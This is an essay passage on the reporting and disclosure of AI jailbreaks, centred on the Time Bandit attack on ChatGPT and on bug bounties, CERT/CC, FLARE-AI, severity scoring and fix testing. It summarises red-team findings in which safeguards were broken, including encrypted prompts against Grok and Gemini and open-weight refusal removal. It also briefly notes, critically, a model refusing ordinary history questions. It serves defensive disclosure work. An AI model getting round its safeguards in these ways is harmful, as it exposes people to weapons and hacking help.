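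A rule that allowed companies to release a model only after it met such a standard would slow those that had neglected their safeguards and hardly affect the rest. Kuszmar might accept this as a form of slower deployment. But the rule would not have stopped the Institute's specialists, because FAR.AI built its standard from defences already in use, and the specialists had broken models that used some of the strongest.

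Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder problem for either approach. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reported that researchers from the university and FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. People can also remove the refusal training. "Now you can just do it from your phone," Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). Slowing the deployment of ChatGPT or Claude would not affect the copies of open-weight models that people already have, and their developers cannot patch those copies.

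But that is also a reason to delay releasing a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can take it back. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It argued that strong safeguards on the leading models could create an "adaptation buffer", time for governments and companies to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Slower releases could lengthen that buffer, though the benefit would depend on how people used the extra time.

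The US government took a much blunter measure in June 2026, when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, as Gleave recounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an objection from the security specialist Kate Moussouris that the researchers had asked for what amounted to ordinary defensive work and that the ban harmed American cyber defence. In FAR.AI's results the following month, Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood testing.

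If the government had treated every jailbreak as grounds for a ban, it would have had to shut down every system the Institute had tested. Any workable slowdown needs a threshold based on criteria such as how hard a model is to break or how dangerous its output is once broken.

Kuszmar's other two proposals are easier to defend. Davies's account of where the gains came from is a good reason to spend more on safety research. On transparency, FAR.AI noted that companies had mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, comparing each model with its predecessor. Customers could learn from this that a product had improved, but not whether a competitor's was a hundred times harder to break.

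## What the case shows about reporting flaws in AI systems

Companies can repair only the weaknesses they know about, and they learn of many from outsiders such as Kuszmar. The software industry has spent about three decades working out how outsiders should report flaws. Some of its methods would have suited Time Bandit unchanged, but others were designed for flaws in code.

### A contact, and a scope that includes jailbreaks

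Ordinary software security practices could have addressed Kuszmar's trouble in reaching OpenAI. Software makers commonly publish an address for security reports, and some promise a reply within a set time. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among companies that provide the models themselves, the figure was 8 per cent. OpenAI had a channel, but it was meant for other kinds of flaw.

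When OpenAI opened its bounty on Bugcrowd in 2023, it wrote on the programme's page that model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form, TechTarget reported. This rule was probably still in force when Kuszmar was looking for a contact, since SC Media mentioned it in January 2025. If so, the referral sent him to a programme that did not cover the kind of flaw he had found.

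The separate form might not have helped much. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including OpenAI's current form for reporting content, and found that OpenAI's form had no arrangement for sharing a report with other organisations or making it public. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know which reporting routes existed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Kuszmar's roundabout route to CERT/CC therefore looks fairly typical. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, had set up a team for AI security incidents a year before he found the jailbreak (Carnegie Mellon University, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*), but he needed a journalist to point him to VINCE.

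Kuszmar could also have tried 0Din, a bug bounty for flaws in language models that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, launched in June 2024. It covered other companies' models and paid up to $15,000. That autumn the programme's manager, Marco Figueroa, published a jailbreak for ChatGPT-4o through it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*. Because Figueroa ran the programme, his case is weak evidence of how quickly 0Din would have handled a stranger's report. 0Din was also a third party, which was Kuszmar's objection to Bugcrowd, but it did accept jailbreaks and could have contacted OpenAI for him.

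OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties, including the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026 for risks that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy, but Time Bandit had no obvious discrete remedy. OpenAI also runs occasional private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gave researchers three weeks to apply and offered a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer ten biology and chemistry questions without setting off moderation. Time Bandit would have been a poor candidate because it took several messages, some of which ChatGPT had flagged in CERT/CC's tests.

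Anthropic was more open to jailbreak reports in 2024, though only from people it had invited. That August it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk subjects, and it later raised the maximum to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). By August 2026 it had also opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with hacking. According to Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other AI developers about it. If OpenAI had had a similar channel in 2024 that also covered weapons, it would have met most of Kuszmar's needs when he first tried to report the flaw.

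Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme but encourages people to report them elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, tried the reporting buttons inside Google's products. They got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a particular bad answer. Excluding jailbreaks is the norm in the industry. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in companies' policies, and only three put them in scope.

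The security company Adversa AI ran into both problems in 2026. It reported an attack on Grok to xAI, the model's maker, on 3 June and wrote again on 4 and 10 August, but had received no reply when SecurityWeek published *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. The attack also worked on Gemini, but Adversa could not report it through Google's disclosure programme because the programme excluded jailbreaks. One version of the attack on Grok could leak a user's data, which is a conventional security harm, so a policy of excluding jailbreak reports would not fully explain xAI's silence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had e-mailed xAI redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions and received only an automated response.

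Established organisations can reach developers more easily. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests many companies' models before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave found that companies listened but disputed how serious a jailbreak was, and did not guarantee they would act on a finding. A freelancer who finds a jailbreak by chance, as Kuszmar did, may have no such contacts and must first get someone to reply.

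### Evidence that is dangerous to send

Someone reporting a software flaw can often prove it harmlessly, for instance by making the target computer open its calculator. But the obvious way to prove that a jailbreak yields weapons instructions is to use it to obtain some. The person reporting the jailbreak can redact the answers, as Barton-Cooper did, but can't redact the method.

In some cases, holding the evidence may itself be a crime, as with real or synthetic sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such material in only one of the 12 reporting systems. Their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, screens for it at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report.

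FLARE-AI would have partly addressed Kuszmar's worry about third parties. A reporter fills in a form, downloads the report and decides who receives it, and by default the tool stores nothing on its server. Kuszmar could have written a usable report without giving it to Bugcrowd, though he would still have had to trust whoever opened it at OpenAI or CERT/CC.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, also called for legal protection for researchers (summarised in Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*). Terms of service often forbid activities that researchers need, such as reverse engineering or automated data collection. The paper proposes a "safe harbor", a promise by the maker not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. Gleave points out that existing promises may not clearly cover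 jailbreaks, because companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises apply to. No published account of Time Bandit mentions a legal threat, so a prompt reply would probably have helped Kuszmar more than a safe harbor.

### How serious, and how often?

Security teams usually score software flaws on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much control it gives them. A jailbreak mostly gives the attacker text, so its severity depends on whether the text is accurate and whether the attacker could have found it anyway. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that are already available online, and OpenAI likewise excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Nobody can say how serious Time Bandit was on these measures, because no specialist publicly checked ChatGPT's answers.

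AI companies usually grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, by unpublished criteria. Gleave argues that this encourages them to understate severity, since a company that advertises a robust model has something to lose by admitting that someone broke it. In 2026 Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, published a common severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. A similar scale for weapons would have let Kuszmar argue from shared criteria instead of his own alarm. He might also have learned from it that he needed a nuclear or weapons specialist to look at the answers.

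Tests are also harder to repeat on a chatbot than on an ordinary program, where the same input to the same version usually causes the same failure. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and its maker can change the model or a filter without telling anyone. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a standard flaw report with timestamps, steps for reproducing the problem and how often the bad output appears. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted to know the model's version, the user's location and whether the user had reached the model through a website, another company's product or a direct software connection.

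This proposal would have improved the evidence on Time Bandit more than any other, though it would not have helped Kuszmar reach OpenAI any sooner. With dates, versions and success rates, readers could have compared his results with those of CERT/CC and BleepingComputer, and might have been able to tell whether OpenAI changed ChatGPT between the tests.

For attacks in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. That is a sensible way to weed out flukes, but it would be too strict for jailbreaks, because an attacker can try again. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in 20 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

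### What would count as a fix?

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a jailbreak has stopped working. If a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 5 per cent needs 59 straight failures, or 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. Showing that the jailbreak still works takes only one success, so even BleepingComputer's small test was informative.

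SecurityWeek could not reproduce Figueroa's jailbreak and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched it. That may have been right, but a handful of failed attempts would be weak evidence of a patch. Adversa's attack on Gemini had become less successful by August 2026, even though Adversa had been unable to report it to Google. Adversa did not know whether Google had updated its filters, its model or both. A maker can thus weaken a jailbreak without seeing a report of it, so a drop in the success rate does not show that the reporting process worked.

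CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the security community to expect slower and less complete fixes for machine learning than for ordinary software. Piao and colleagues report that Google went further, saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Gleave is more optimistic, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples of it. Google and Gleave could both be right, since blocking one class would still leave others.

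A reasonable test for Time Bandit would have run the same set of conversations before and after OpenAI's changes, covering several centuries and several forbidden subjects. It would also have included ordinary history questions, because a model that refused to discuss gunpowder at all would pass the safety part of the test but couldn't help a student learn about it. CERT/CC could then have reported how far the jailbreak's success rate had fallen. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to publish how long each maker takes to fix jailbreaks, but the clearinghouse would first have to define what counts as fixed.

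### Telling other makers and the public

The CERT Coordination Center lists OpenAI as the only company it notified about Time Bandit, although Kuszmar had some success using it on Gemini. It is unclear when he tried Gemini or whether he told CERT/CC about it. A coordinator can often identify who else to warn about a software flaw by checking which products contain the faulty component. But two chatbots can have the same weakness without sharing any code, so somebody has to test each one.

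People who report flaws seldom check whether other companies' systems share them. They are "not looking across all the vendors", Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Those who do find a shared weakness have to tell each company separately, which could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

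Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected company, set how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a modest start, designed to send one report to many recipients, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. One of the systems it connects to is VINCE, where SEI staff can check whether other makers' products have the same flaw.

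That check might have brought Google into the Time Bandit case. FLARE-AI's automatic routing would have been less reliable because it depends on which models the reporter names, so Kuszmar would have had to list Gemini himself. Developers could also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brokered an information-sharing agreement that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft plan for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors.

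Publicizing a flaw has different benefits and risks for a chatbot than for software that users install. After a software maker releases a patch, a public notice can prompt people to install it. ChatGPT's users had nothing to install, but the notice about Time Bandit could still warn other makers and businesses that had built products on GPT-4o, and it put some pressure on OpenAI. Copying a jailbreak, however, may take no more skill than typing, and CERT/CC and BleepingComputer both described Time Bandit publicly while it still worked.

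Waiting for a complete fix would not have been a good alternative. In its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI (2025) asks people who report security flaws to keep the details private until it has a solution or sufficient mitigation. If this were applied to jailbreaks, researchers might have to stay silent indefinitely. A deadline such as CERT/CC's 45 days prevents this, and Adversa gave xAI at least 68 days. The better compromise is Gleave's proposal for non-disclosure agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs private but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period.

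### Should jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities?

Well before Time Bandit, CERT/CC researchers Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. People still disagree about whether they should. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that attacks such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, so Time Bandit would not have qualified on either count. McIlvenny, by contrast, expects the SEI to issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes for flaws reported through FLARE-AI.

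The practical objection that there are too many jailbreaks matters more than the definition. FAR.AI's automated tests found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models it examined. Forecasters already expected the CVE catalogue to gain between 50,000 and 70,000 entries in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Many jailbreaks are trivial, and some produce only rude language. If coordinators opened a case for each new wording, they could spend their time on flaws that do little harm and that nobody can completely fix, and respond later to attacks on hospitals' computers.

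Coordinators can address part of this problem through triage, by treating many wordings as one weakness and giving priority to jailbreaks that produce dangerous, accurate answers or work on several makers' products. CERT/CC did something similar with Inception, covering eight services in a single note. Time Bandit would have been a less clear case for priority, because it had a limited effect on Gemini and its answers may not have been accurate.

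But triage also takes work, because somebody has to try the jailbreak on several products and find specialists to judge the answers before knowing whether the case deserves the effort. One response is to ask more of the reporter. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued for a disclosure process that covers more than security vulnerabilities. In a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes.

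That would spare coordinators a lot of sorting, but a strict version could shut out people like Kuszmar, who worked alone and, as far as is known, without a weapons expert. Longpre and colleagues chose a compromise for FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. With a short first report like this, an AI developer could ask for success rates and expert checks only when the flaw looked serious. OpenAI could have done this in 2024 without paying for jailbreaks or calling them vulnerabilities, though someone would have had to read the reports.
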